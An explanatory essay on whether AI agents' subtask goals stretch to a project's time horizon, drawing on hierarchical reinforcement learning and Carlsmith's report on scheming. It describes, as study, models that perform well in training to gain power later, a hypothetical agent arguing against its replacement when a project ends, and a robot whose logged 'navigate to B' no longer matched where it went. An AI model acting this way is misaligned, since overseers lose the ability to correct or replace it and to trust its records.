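# Whether the goals of subtasks take on the time horizon of the larger project in AI agents

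## What a completion goal is and how a longer project could stretch it

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking one action after another, such as reading a file or running a command, and using the results to choose the next. A completion goal is a goal that ends when a particular task does. An agent with only such goals has little reason to gather resources for later use or to resist a shutdown, which makes completion goals look comparatively safe. But developers increasingly train agents on long projects divided into subtasks, and each subtask serves something that continues after it. The goal an agent learns for a subtask might end with that subtask, last as long as the project, or conceivably extend beyond it.

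Suppose an agent runs a web shop for a year, and one morning it is told to fix a bug that stops customers from logging in. That goal is complete once customers can log in again, and no further action serves it after that. The goal of keeping the shop working is never complete in this way, because a shop that works today may break tomorrow when a security certificate expires or a supplier changes its catalogue.

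Long before language models, computer scientists distinguished goals that an agent can complete from goals that it must keep meeting. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, write about agents whose programmers spell out their beliefs and goals explicitly. In their example, a Mars rover has an achievement goal of performing a science experiment, which it drops once it has the result, and a maintenance goal of always keeping enough battery charge to get back to base. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, calls these transient and invariant goals. A self-driving car drops the transient goal of parking once it has parked, but the invariant goal of never colliding with anything is never complete.

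In systems like the rover, anyone can look up which kind of goal the agent has, because a programmer wrote it down. A trained language model has no such list, so observers have to infer its goals from what it does. Usually, an agent that wants only the bug fixed and an agent that wants the shop to thrive will do the same thing. They behave differently when the two goals conflict. Harland and colleagues note that an agent does well to suspend an achievement goal when it foresees that the goal will break a maintenance goal. If the login repair would take the site down for an hour on the busiest shopping day of the year, an agent with only the completion goal would go ahead, while one that cares about the shop would wait until night.

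### Projects, sessions and episodes

A project is a larger piece of work made of several subtasks, usually too long for one sitting. *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work for AI agents, includes a typical example, refinancing a company's debt. Due diligence informs the financing terms, the terms go into a financial model, and the resulting analyses support the talks with lenders. Early conclusions constrain later ones, and the project ends with a final package of documents. A unit is any part of a project that developers train or run as a single piece, such as a subtask or a job that the main agent hands to a second agent, called a subagent.

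A language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a year of running a shop would overflow it many times. The work is therefore split into sessions, each of which takes place within one continuous context. When the window fills up, the agent can replace the long history with a short summary (context compaction) or leave written notes for a successor, and a new session begins. The AI company Anthropic describes a coding setup in which one agent broke a product specification into a task list and another built the features one at a time, leaving written material to carry the context across sessions.

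An episode, unlike a session, is one attempt at a task, from its start state to its end, after which the reward comes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, criticizes the literature for confusing the two, so that "long-term" memory sometimes means memory beyond the episode and sometimes memory beyond the session. The survey notes that a session can contain several episodes or none, and that one episode can run across several sessions if the system preserves its state in between. In the shop, the agent might work on the login bug all morning, fill its context window, write a summary and finish in the afternoon. That is two sessions, but only one episode if the reward comes when the bug is fixed. If the reward instead depends on the shop's results at the end of the year, the whole year is one episode and the login repair is a small part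 of it. The distinction matters here because the end of a session limits what the agent can remember, while the end of an episode limits, at least in theory, what the reward can reflect.

"Horizon" is more confusing, because the word has several accepted uses. The horizon of a reward or a goal is how far into the future it takes consequences into account. Chen and colleagues use the word for the number of steps a task requires. People who measure AI progress use an agent's "time horizon" to mean the length of task, in the hours a human would need, that the agent completes with some fixed reliability such as 50%. Neither of these measures how far ahead an agent's goals extend. For example, an agent could complete a task that would take a human a week without caring what happens afterwards.

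### What training pays for

Developers train agents for such work largely by reinforcement learning. The agent makes many attempts at a task. A reward, which is just a number, scores what it did, and an algorithm then adjusts the model so that the actions that led to higher reward become more likely next time. In the textbook version the algorithm aims, at each step *t*, at the sum of the rewards still to come:

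G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T

where *T* is the last step of the episode. Many set-ups also shrink later rewards by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward *k* steps ahead counts for only γ^(k−1) of its face value. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 39%. The horizon of the reward therefore depends on where the episode ends and on how steep the discount is.

Nothing after *T* appears in the sum, and the state in which an episode ends has, by convention, a value of zero. If the login repair is an episode of its own, and the repair happens to break the checkout page, the broken page costs the agent nothing unless somebody wrote a check for it into the reward. (Designers can get around this by assigning an exit value, a worth for the state in which a subtask leaves things.)

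The end of what developers call an episode need not be the limit of what training rewards. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes the incentivized episode from the intuitive episode. The incentivized episode is the span of consequences that training directly punishes a model for ignoring. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, 2023, that span cannot exceed six months, because no update to the model could have depended on anything later. It may well be far shorter. The intuitive episode is whatever natural-seeming unit developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's exchange with one user.

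The two often coincide, since developers tend to give the reward at the end of the intuitive episode and then reset the environment. Carlsmith gives examples where they differ. In one, an agent can each day either take 1 point of reward for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and each day is called an episode. Whether training pushes the agent to give depends on the learning algorithm, and in experiments some simple agents have learned to give while others have not. Another example is the training of language models on text. Even if we call the prediction of a single token, a fragment of a word, an episode, training still pushes the model to think further ahead, because by default it also favours computations that help with later tokens.

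*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) similarly argues, from an engineering perspective, that whether a boundary matters to the agent depends on what the resets and boundaries make available to it, not on the label "episode".

Incentives also do not determine which goal a model learns. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could learn that goal, or it could learn to maximize gold coins over all time. Both goals may earn the same reward as long as the model has no chance to trade coins now for coins later. The second is a beyond-episode goal, meaning one about what happens after the incentivized episode has ended.

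A commenter on Carlsmith's LessWrong post thinks its central notion, the episode, is confused. The commenter argues that developers can know which events cause the training updates, but cannot know "by definition" what those updates teach a model to care about. For instance, a reward given today could go to whatever behaviour best indicates concern for next year. The commenter suggests "incentivizing episode" as a better name. The objection seems right about the phrase "by definition", and it means we can't infer from a short episode that a model is short-sighted. The term can still be used to ask which later events could have changed the reward in a given training run.

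### From the subtask to the project

Training on a long project could stretch the goals of its subtasks. Fixing a login bug matters to an online shop because customers who can log in buy things. When developers train an agent on a whole year of running the shop, the reward depends on the shop's results, and some of it is credited to what the agent did during the repair. (Deciding how much credit each action gets is the problem of credit assignment.) Actions that helped the shop, such as also testing the checkout page, leaving a note for the next session, or putting off a risky change until night, tend to get more reward than those that only closed the ticket. Training strengthens whatever in the model produced those actions, and a concern for the shop may produce them most reliably. An agent with that concern would treat the login repair as one step in running the shop, and its goal would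 outlast the ticket.

The last step is the weak one. The same careful behaviour could come from an agent that wants only to close the ticket, but has learned that a ticket counts as closed only when login works, checkout works and the note is written. Both agents would earn the same reward, so the reward alone does not favour either.

A completion goal has an end condition, but it does not automatically have a deadline. Carlsmith considers a model that gets five minutes for each math problem. "Solve the math problem I've been given" seems a natural goal for it to learn, and the model might still care, after the five minutes are up, whether the problem gets solved. Training does push against the more extreme versions of this goal, since a model that spent its time writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century would lose reward. Still, an agent that runs out of time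 with the login bug half fixed may care whether the bug gets fixed tomorrow, even if it isn't working on a year-long project. A goal can also be confined to the episode without mentioning time, as when a model cares only that its answer is honest and not about what follows from the answer.

If a project's time horizon does pass down to its subtasks, it could do so through the reward, the text the agent reads, or the way learned habits generalize.

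Reward is the most direct way a longer project could stretch a completion goal. *Mosaic* (2026) describes a training method for agents whose runs span several sessions, including ordinary work, compaction and subagent sessions. The method derives one training signal from the outcome of the entire run. It also rewards individual sessions for how much more probable the correct answer became between the session's start and its end. A session that only writes a summary is therefore rewarded for what the summary contributes to an answer given in a later session. If the developers had scored each summary on its own neatness, reward could not have stretched the goal in this way. They may have reason to score each piece of work on its own, since feedback on short work is less noisy than feedback on long work.

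The text route, in which the prompt describes the larger project, needs no training on projects. *OneDayAgent* (2026), a system for running agents on long tasks, includes the whole original task in each subtask's prompt, labelled "for reference only", and tells the agent to complete just the current subtask. The agent therefore learns what the project is for. How much this affects its work has to be tested, and the effect may vary with small changes of wording. If the agent does take on the project's time horizon this way, it should lose it when the text is removed.

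Habits are the hardest route to pin down. Carlsmith suggests that models trained on longer episodes will be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and will have better models of them, and that goals about the far future could develop more easily in such models. He offers this tentatively and calls parts of it especially speculative. One could look for this effect by taking the agent trained in the shop and asking it to fix a login bug in someone else's code, with no project in the prompt and no reward for anything beyond the repair. If it still behaved as though it had a year of shopkeeping ahead, the text in its context could not be the explanation.

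### The end of the year

"Run the shop for a year" is a maintenance goal that expires when the year ends. If an agent's goal for the login repair stretched to cover the whole project, the agent would care about the shop until December 31 and then stop. That horizon is much longer than the ticket's but still bounded. People discussing long-running agents easily confuse such an agent with one that cares about the indefinite future.

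Carlsmith uses an exaggerated example to separate goals within a training episode from goals beyond it. If a model is trained on month-long episodes, training penalizes it for ignoring what happens within the month. Training does not push it to care about distant galaxies in the year five trillion, since no update can depend on what happens there. A model that did care about those galaxies would be penalized for giving up reward within the month for their sake, though it could avoid this by working out that good behaviour in training was the way to serve them. So reward can extend a model's time horizon only as far as the reward itself reaches, which for a finite project means the project's end. A longer horizon has to come about in some other way.

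A completion goal's time horizon might stretch through generalization. Carlsmith reports an argument that goals do not come with time limits by default, and that making a model indifferent to everything after a certain date takes extra work. He adds that models may not measure time in days. An agent trained to finish its errands within 100 clicks has learned a limit in clicks, and it is unclear how that limit would translate into calendar time in the real world. He also has a hazy intuition, which he admits he cannot justify, that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to end up caring about all of the future than one trained to care about five minutes.

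An endless goal might also come from the instruction. *Agents in the Large* (2026) distinguishes a long-horizon task, which ends when its objective is resolved, from a long-lived setting, which persists from one task to the next. If the shopkeeper's brief left out the words "for a year", the agent would have an endless goal because its owner gave it one, not because it had learned to look past an end date.

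An agent that cares about an online shop only until its project ends in December and one that cares about it indefinitely will fix a login bug in June with the same care. The difference shows at the end date. On December 31, the first agent hands over the passwords, while the second has a reason to have renewed the hosting contract or to argue against its replacement. Diligence on behalf of a project is therefore good evidence that an agent's goal extends beyond its subtask, but poor evidence about what the agent would do after the project ends.

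## A robot leaving a room: subtasks with and without the project's value

In some programs much smaller than a language model, it is easy to find where a project's value enters a subtask, because that value is a number that a programmer typed in or the program computed. These programs use hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a programmer divides a task into subtasks and a learning algorithm finds a policy for each, meaning a rule that picks an action in every situation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999) illustrates the main weakness of one such method, MAXQ, with a robot that has to cross a maze of two rooms.

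### Two doors

The robot starts somewhere in the left-hand room and must reach a goal, G, in the right-hand room. An upper door and a lower door connect the rooms. The robot can move north, south or east, and each move gives a reward of −1, so the shortest route has the highest total reward. Dietterich splits the trip into two subtasks. Exit ends when the robot leaves the left-hand room by either door, and GotoGoal ends when it reaches G.

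To define a subtask in MAXQ, a programmer supplies a test for when it is over, a list of the actions it may use, and an exit value for each state in which it can end. Dietterich calls this value a pseudo-reward because the environment never gives it. The algorithm uses it to choose actions inside the subtask but leaves it out of the reward estimate passed to the parent task, because it would distort that estimate.

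Suppose both doors have an exit value of 0. Then only distance counts, and the robot takes the nearer door. From a cell 3 moves from the lower door and 5 from the upper, the lower door scores −3 and the upper −5, so the robot leaves by the lower one. But G is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower, so the robot saves 2 moves in the left-hand room and then takes 4 extra in the right-hand one.

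The remedy is to give each door its true value, which is what the rest of the trip costs from there: −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower. From the same cell, the lower door now scores −3 − 6 = −9 and the upper door −5 − 2 = −7, and the robot goes up. If *u* and *l* are the distances to the upper and lower doors, the upper door wins whenever

u + 2 < l + 6, which is the same as u < l + 4.

The robot will therefore make up to 3 extra moves to reach the upper door. If the upper door is 4 moves further away than the lower one, the two tie, and beyond that the lower door is better for the whole trip. Dietterich treats leaving by the upper door as the better policy from every cell, so his room presumably has no cells where the lower door is better. With exit values of 0, the robot takes the nearer door. Apart from ties, the two versions of Exit disagree only where the upper door is 1, 2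 or 3 moves further away, and there taking the nearer door makes the whole trip 3, 2 or 1 moves longer, respectively.

In cells closer to the upper door, both versions send the robot the same way. To tell them apart, someone could start the robot lower down, or move G to the bottom of the right-hand room, let the robot learn the new layout, and see whether it changes doors.

### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

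A policy is recursively optimal, in Dietterich's terms, if every subtask maximizes its own reward, including whatever exit values the programmer chose, given how the subtasks beneath it behave. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most total reward of all the policies that the division into subtasks allows. A bad division can still rule out the best policy, for instance by imposing the wrong order of work. With exit values of zero, the nearest-door policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal, while with exit values of −2 and −6, the robot's policy is both.

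To use the true values, programmers would have to know how the rest of the task goes before the robot has learned it. Dietterich discusses a method that Dean and Lin published in 1995. It starts from guesses, solves the subtasks, works out what each door is worth under the resulting policy, and repeats with the new numbers. This reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the problem repeatedly can take as long as solving it undivided. In his own experiments, Dietterich mostly gave 0 to end states that counted as success and a fixed penalty, such as −100, to all the others.

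Dietterich also has a more positive reason to settle for recursive optimality: programmers can reuse a subtask that the algorithm solved without its context. Suppose G is sometimes at the top of the right-hand room and sometimes at the bottom. With the true exit values, the robot's choice of door depends on where G is, so Exit has to take G's position into account. With exit values of zero, a single policy for Exit works in both cases, though it is ideal in neither. Dietterich describes the zeros as a barrier that keeps information about value from passing between Exit and its surroundings. Similarly, an agent that fixes login bugs without regard for the shop around it can fix them in any shop.

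The barrier also lets the algorithm leave out large parts of the world, which can determine whether dividing the task is worthwhile. Dietterich's standard example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid that picks up a passenger at one of four marked places and delivers them to another. If every subtask had to track the full state of the world, MAXQ would store 14,000 numbers, compared with 3,000 for an undivided learner. But the navigation subtask needs only the taxi's position and its target, not whether the taxi is carrying a passenger. In one of his experiments, MAXQ learned roughly three times as fast as an undivided learner when it could leave out such details, and much more slowly when it could not.

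### A loop between two rooms

An isolated subtask can keep the robot from its goal if success is defined badly. Dietterich gives the robot a fourth move, west, and defines the subtask for the right-hand room so that it ends successfully when the robot reaches G or leaves the room. He calls this definition very natural because it resembles the one for Exit. But from nearly every cell in the right-hand room, a door is closer than G, so the robot goes back out. Exit then begins again and sends it back in. Both subtasks succeed every time, yet the robot never reaches G unless it starts near it. The fix is to count only reaching G as success.

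A similar problem came up in a larger maze of hallways and intersections, which Dietterich borrowed from Ron Parr's dissertation. If the subtask of leaving a hallway ends at any intersection, the robot learns to take one step back into the intersection it just left, because that one is the easiest to reach. Dietterich had to add the requirement that it be a different intersection. Parr's own method did not need this requirement because it learns the policy for every subtask from the reward for the whole problem, and a step backwards brings the robot no closer to the final goal. Learning subtasks from the value of the whole project thus protects against badly worded ones, which is useful when nobody can foresee every loophole.

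### The reward that comes after

Dietterich saw a direct trade-off between subtasks that serve the whole task and subtasks that can ignore most of it. Later researchers softened it. Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a method that lets subtasks ignore a good deal of the world and still arrives at a hierarchically optimal policy. It relies on splitting the value of an action into three parts, which Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, write as

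Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e

Here Q is the total reward to expect if the agent takes a certain action now and then carries on with its policy. Q_r is the reward during the action itself, Q_c is the reward from then until the current subroutine ends (a subroutine being a subtask written as a piece of program), and Q_e is all the reward after it ends. For the maze cell 3 moves from the lower door and 5 from the upper, the sums look like this:

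| First move towards | During the move (Q_r) | Until Exit ends (Q_c) | After Exit ends (Q_e) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower door | −1 | −2 | −6 | −9 |
| Upper door | −1 | −4 | −2 | −7 |

MAXQ uses only Q_r and Q_c, which gives −3 and −5, so the robot goes to the lower door. Q_e represents the project's horizon as a number. In the maze it covers only the walk from the door to G, but it can cover much more in a longer job. Marthi and colleagues consider a taxi that serves one passenger after another. When the taxi chooses a turn on the way to a pick-up, Q_e includes the fare from that passenger and every later one.

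Q_e is hard to learn because it can depend on almost anything. But in a test on a 6-by-6 grid with two waiting passengers, a learner without Q_e ended up performing slightly worse than learners that took it into account. It was too willing to accept generous passengers with remote destinations, because it ignored how far the trip would leave it from the next fare.

Marthi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by having the parent subroutine pass its child a function that gives the value of each state in which the child could end. The child then has to consider only how its choices affect where it ends up. This leaves most of the world out of the calculation, keeping only what the child can change and the parent's future reward depends on. In their example, a taxi driver who owns shares need not follow the stock market to decide whether to turn left. If a navigation subroutine can end only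 with the taxi at the passenger's location, Q_e is the same for every route and can be omitted entirely. This no longer holds if the taxi's fuel level is also tracked, because some routes leave less in the tank than others.

So a project's value changes how an agent should do a subtask only if the subtask can end in different states that matter later. Few real subtasks are as simple as driving to an address with no fuel to track. An agent repairing a login, for example, can leave behind code that nobody else can follow.

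Ignoring such leftovers can do far more harm than wasting a few moves. In *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning*, Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes (2008) imagine a driver who passes a gas station on the way to the store with enough fuel to get there. Stopping wastes time if the only task is to reach the store, but it is the right choice if the driver would otherwise be unable to get from the store to a gas station. They built the same problem into a version of Dietterich's maze, with a tank that holds 5 units of fuel, a pump in the left-hand room only, and a penalty of 10 for each move on an empty tank. The recursively optimal policy leaves by the lower door without refuelling and scores −50, while the hierarchically optimal one fills up, leaves by the upper door and scores 3.

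Their solution is for the parent task to give its subtask a subsidy for ending in a useful state. The subsidy equals the value of that state to the parent, minus the value of the worst possible end state. In the original maze, the subsidy would be 4 for the upper door and 0 for the lower, so the cell from before would score −5 + 4 = −1 for the upper door and −3 for the lower. The robot would make the same choice with −2 and −6 in place of 4 and 0, because only the difference between the doors matters. Schultink and colleagues offer no proof that their method always finds the hierarchically optimal policy. It did so in the fuel maze, but on a larger taxi problem with fuel it was not clearly better than MAXQ, apparently because that problem left little room for improvement.

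Value from the whole task can also make a subtask fail at its own goal. In an earlier paper by Andre and Russell, *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2000), a robot delivers mail around a building and, when there is none, patrols four places where extra rewards sometimes appear. The programmers assumed that patrolling was the best use of its spare time. But the penalty for late mail was so large that waiting in the mail room earned more reward, and the robot learned to do this by "retargeting" its navigation routine. When the program called the routine with a destination, the robot stayed where it was. After Andre and Russell changed the program to prevent loitering, the robot earned less reward, but its navigation routine once again took it to the destination it was given.

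This counts in favor of the barrier, because when a robot inherits the project's value, someone who reads "navigate to B" in its log can't conclude that it went to B.

### Ending a subtask and breaking it off

The robot in the two-room maze continues with Exit until it is through a door. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rules like this confuse when a task ends, which determines which rewards count towards it, with when the agent may drop the task and choose again. ("Semi-Markov" refers to decision problems in which one choice can last for several moves.) In their framework, every task has a reward for each move and an exit reward for the state in which it ends. The exit reward can be the parent's value, like the true numbers at the two doors, or zero, as it is for the nearest-door robot. A separate interruption rule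 determines when control returns to a higher level.

They demonstrate the difference on a grid with a block in the middle. An agent has to get from the bottom edge to the top left corner, at −1 a move, by a left-hand corridor (12 moves) or a right-hand one (14). It travels by subgoals, each of them a cell exactly five moves away, and the exit reward for each is zero. The bottom cell of each corridor has a 50% chance of throwing the agent forward when it arrives, by two cells on the left and all the way to the top on the right. Liu and Jing compare two ways of training the upper level, which picks the subgoals, and two ways of running the agent afterwards:

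| Upper level learned to choose for an agent that | Run: must finish each subgoal | Run: may choose again at every move |
|---|---|---|
| must finish each subgoal | −12 | −11 |
| may choose again at every move | −14 | −8 |

In the upper row, the agent goes left. If the bottom cell throws it past its first subgoal, an agent that must finish its subgoals walks back one cell to touch the one it missed, so it takes 12 moves whether or not it is thrown ahead. An agent that can choose again picks a subgoal further along and arrives in 10 moves when it is thrown ahead, and in 11 on average.

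In the lower row, the agent goes right. If it may choose again, it can step off the bottom cell and back on, using 2 moves per try, until the cell throws it to the top. This adds 2 moves on average, so the trip takes an average of 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 moves. If the agent has to finish each subgoal, it needs 14 moves whether or not the cell throws it to the top, because after a throw it has to walk back down half the corridor to reach the subgoal it passed.

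Of the 4-point improvement from −12 to −8, 1 point comes from letting an already trained agent switch subgoals before finishing one, and 3 come from also allowing this during training. Exit values contribute nothing, since they are zero in all four cases. The subtasks don't account for the whole trip, but the agent still gets there in a third fewer moves because the level above can take it off a subgoal that is no longer useful.

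Something similar happened in less artificial problems. In a simulated robot navigation task with random disturbances, letting a trained agent choose again at every move raised its success rate from 49.1% to 72.1%. In three other simulated robot tasks, the gain was only 2 or 3 percentage points. Choosing again at every move isn't always better. Liu and Jing prove that it is best for two-level hierarchies, and for deeper ones where the top task can itself call any subtask that its descendants can call. They also give a counterexample outside those conditions. Agents that chose again at every move from the start of training did worse, too, because the interruptions kept breaking up their practice of each subtask.

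By the same logic, a main agent that can cancel a subagent's job halfway through could supply some of the foresight the subagent lacks, so the subagent could keep the plain goal of finishing its task. The analogy is imperfect, because an interrupted subtask in the grid loses control of the agent, whereas a language model might keep trying to finish what it started.

### Picking up a bottle

The exit-value problem arises when robots handle real objects. Suppose a household robot has to fetch a bottle and then pour from it. Gripping the neck from above may be the quickest way to lift the bottle but make it very hard to pour. If fetching is a separate subtask with an exit value of 0, any firm grip is as good as any other. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on a system that helps robots recover from mistakes, describes a similar problem. A robot that drops an object and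 picks it up again may then hold it in an orientation that prevents the robot from putting it where it belongs.

One solution is to make the later subtask work from more of the states in which the earlier one might end. In *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (2026), a program called Serve has a robot approach and pick up a bottle, approach a cup, pour, and return the bottle. The Pour skill calculates where the mouth of the bottle has to go from the container's shape and how the gripper is holding it, then tilts the bottle in steps of 5 degrees. The Pick skill therefore needs no information about cups, and the same program works for bottles and cans. Each skill has inputs, a set of basic capabilities, parameters, a stopping condition and a response to failure, but no ranking of the states in which it might end. This is Dietterich's barrier again, and it also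 makes the skills reusable. The approach works as long as the robot can still pour with the grip it has.

Sometimes an earlier subtask has to take the later ones into account. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) deals with robots that perform a sequence of learned skills, where a skill often fails because the previous one left things in a state it can't handle. Existing methods train each skill to end in a state from which the next can start, but small deviations still build up until a later skill fails. The paper's method instead steers each skill towards end states from which the robot is likely to complete all the remaining subtasks. For example, a robot that has to pour from a bottle and then put it back would choose a grip that suits both.

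### Where the inherited value stops

None of these ways of passing value down adds value from beyond the top-level task. Marthi and colleagues prove that Q_e can be expanded into a sum. The value of the state in which a subroutine ends is what its parent can still earn from there, plus the value of the state in which the parent ends, and so on up to the top-level routine, which has no parent to add anything. Liu and Jing likewise give the top task an exit reward of zero, whether or not the subtasks in the hierarchy inherit their parent's value.

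In the two-room maze, Exit inherits its value directly from the whole trip, which ends at G. A robot that arrives there with a flat battery scores as well as one with a full charge. If Pick inherited its value from Serve, the robot would choose a grip that suited pouring and putting the bottle back, but it would gain nothing by leaving some of the drink for the next guest. Adding more layers of subtasks in between would not make the robot value anything after the largest task ends.

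How far ahead a subtask looks therefore depends on how the developer wrote the top task. Schultink and colleagues note that in a problem with no final state, the top task never completes. The value a subtask inherits then has no fixed end point, though a discount can still limit its reach. The taxi problem of Marthi and colleagues is an intermediate case, because the episode may end after each drop-off. If the chance of that is 1 in 100, the value passed to the routine for picking up a single passenger covers about a hundred passengers on average. In a program like this, a reader can work out the figure from the code. Developers of language-model agents seldom write exit values down. They determine how far ahead a subtask looks less directly, for instance when they decide how to share credit among the segments of a long run.

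## An agent choosing day by day: when incentives cross episode boundaries

A developer who wants an agent to ignore everything after the current step can set the discount rate to 0, so that only the immediate reward counts. Whether the agent then learns to ignore the future depends on the rest of the training method. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested several methods on a very simple agent that can take a small gain now or give it up for a larger one at the next step.

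The paper's title refers to learners that improve their scores by changing the situations they will face. A news site, for example, might score its recommendation program on how well it predicts clicks. The program can raise its score by getting better at predicting, or by driving away readers with unusual tastes so that the remaining readers are easier to predict. Driving readers away raises the score only later, so a program that ignores the future shouldn't learn to do it. Krueger and colleagues wanted short-sighted learners, so their agent passes the test if it takes the immediate reward. Someone who wants an agent to look after an online shop for a year would count that choice as a failure.

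### Half a point today, one point tomorrow

The game is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous choice. Carlsmith's example of an agent that takes or gives each day is a version of it with different payoffs. Here, too, it is easiest to picture each step as a day. Every day the agent either takes (the paper calls this defecting) or gives (cooperating), and its reward depends on today's choice and yesterday's:

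| | Takes today | Gives today |
|---|---|---|
| Took yesterday | −1/2 | −1 |
| Gave yesterday | +1/2 | 0 |

Taking always earns half a point more than giving today but loses a full point tomorrow. An agent that always gives earns 0 points a day, while one that always takes loses half a point a day. With a discount rate of γ, the point that giving saves tomorrow is worth γ today, so giving is better if γ is above 1/2. If γ is 0, the agent should take.

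The agent can't see what it chose yesterday, and its whole policy is a single number that sets the probability of taking.

### Policy gradients learn to take

The basic method is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly. After each choice, it makes that choice more likely if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the size of the reward. After a day of giving, taking earns +1/2 and becomes more likely, while giving earns 0 and changes nothing. After a day of taking, both choices bring a penalty, but the penalty for giving is twice as large. In runs that used only this method, the agent almost always learned to take.

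Carlsmith wonders in a footnote whether yesterday's gift could still reinforce giving, since an agent that tends to give has more good days. In this game the effect cancels out. Suppose the agent gives 80% of the time, and yesterday's gift adds a point to today's reward. REINFORCE credits that point to whatever the agent does today, but makes smaller adjustments for choices that were already likely. On the 80% of days when the agent gives, the point pushes it towards giving by only 0.2. On the other 20% of days, the point pushes it towards taking by 0.8. Since 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8, the two pushes cancel on average, leaving only the half point that giving takes off the same day's reward.

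REINFORCE with a discount rate of 0 credits an action only with the reward from the same day, even though yesterday's agent and today's are the same program with practically the same policy.

### Q-learning can learn to give

Q-learning keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. Here, with a discount rate of 0 and nothing to observe, the estimate for giving is the average reward on days when the agent gave, and likewise for taking. On 10% of days the agent chooses at random, so it keeps trying both.

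These averages contain no future rewards, but they do depend on which days the agent happened to give or take. If the agent's choice today were unrelated to yesterday's, half of its giving days and half of its taking days would follow a gift. Taking would then average 0 and giving −1/2, so taking would look better. But when an agent has settled habits, most of its giving days follow other giving days and earn 0, and most of its taking days follow other taking days and earn −1/2. Giving then looks better, although it never raised the reward on the day itself. Similarly, a shop owner who stays open late only in December might conclude that late opening brings in customers, when the holiday season is the cause.

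If *g* is the share of giving days that came after a giving day, and *t* the share of taking days that did, the averages are

giving: g − 1  taking: t − 1/2

and giving looks better when g − t is more than 1/2. In the runs where the agent learned to give most of the time, both averages hovered around −0.07. That means 93% of giving days followed a gift, compared with 43% of taking days. Since the agent must switch from giving to taking about as often as it switches back, it must have given on about 86% of days, which agrees with the 80–90% in the paper's plots.

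The two averages stay close together because each habit eventually leads the agent to switch to the other. When a steady giver takes at random, it earns +1/2, which raises the average for taking. If that average overtakes the one for giving, the agent starts taking, earns +1/2 at most once more, and then loses half a point every day until the average drops and it goes back to giving. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarizes a 2021 theoretical result by Bell and colleagues that fits this pattern. When rewards depend on the agent's own policy, learners that rely on value estimates cannot settle on a policy if the estimates it produces favor a different action. Always giving is such a policy, because taking looks better by half a point to an agent that always gives.

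To get this result, Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one false memory of taking the day after it had taken, with a reward of −1/2, and started the game as though it had given the day before. Without this setup, the agent always learned to take. With it, 10 of 30 agents learned to give most of the time. Carlsmith reprints the plots of five runs, in which three agents learn to take and two give almost 90% of the time. The habit of giving was still there after 50,000 steps, though Krueger and colleagues have no proof that it would last forever.

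### Selection among learners

Adding a second layer of training, called population-based training, made giving easier to produce. Many learners train side by side, and at regular intervals the algorithm ranks them, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues trained each learner with REINFORCE at a discount rate of 0 and ranked the learners only by their reward on the last day of the interval. Large populations and short intervals together often led the agents to give more than they took.

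The ranking favors giving because a learner's reward on the last day depends partly on what it did the day before. A learner that gives with a fixed probability *p* earns (*p* − 1)/2 a day on average, so learners that give more often tend to rank higher. REINFORCE instead compares two choices on the same day, and taking always earns more in that comparison.

This works even if selection happens every day. Krueger and colleagues work through the beginning of an example with five agents that always give, until one of them starts to take. There is no learning apart from selection, which overwrites one agent per day. The rest of the table follows from the same rules:

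| Day | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes, +1/2 | gives, 0 | give, 0 | copies 1 over 2 |
| 2 | takes, −1/2 | takes, +1/2 | give, 0 | copies 2 over 1, which changes nothing |
| 3 | takes, −1/2 | takes, −1/2 | give, 0 | copies a giver over 1 |
| 4 | gives, −1 | takes, −1/2 | give, 0 | copies a giver over 1 again |
| 5 | gives, 0 | takes, −1/2 | give, 0 | copies a giver over 2 |
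| 6 | gives, 0 | gives, −1 | give, 0 | copies a giver over 2 again |
| 7 | gives, 0 | gives, 0 | give, 0 | all equal |

The taking behavior spreads to one other agent and then dies out, because each taker profits only once before it bears the consequences of its own choice.

To separate the possible causes, Krueger and colleagues replaced the ranking with a second REINFORCE loop that adjusts the policy according to the total reward over the last *T* days. Agents learned to give only if *T* was more than 1. An agent that gives on all *T* days loses *T*/2 and gets back *T* − 1, because the return on its last gift comes after the window ends, so giving raises its total reward only if *T* is more than 2. Agents can therefore learn to give because of a longer window, as in this loop, or because of the link between an agent's habits and its circumstances, as in Q-learning. Both causes can operate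 in population-based training.

They also found a way to suppress giving, called context swapping. Every day, each learner moves to a different copy of the game, so its gift raises a rival's score. Giving dropped almost to the level seen without selection. With 10 learners and selection every day, giving still occurred up to 20% of the time.

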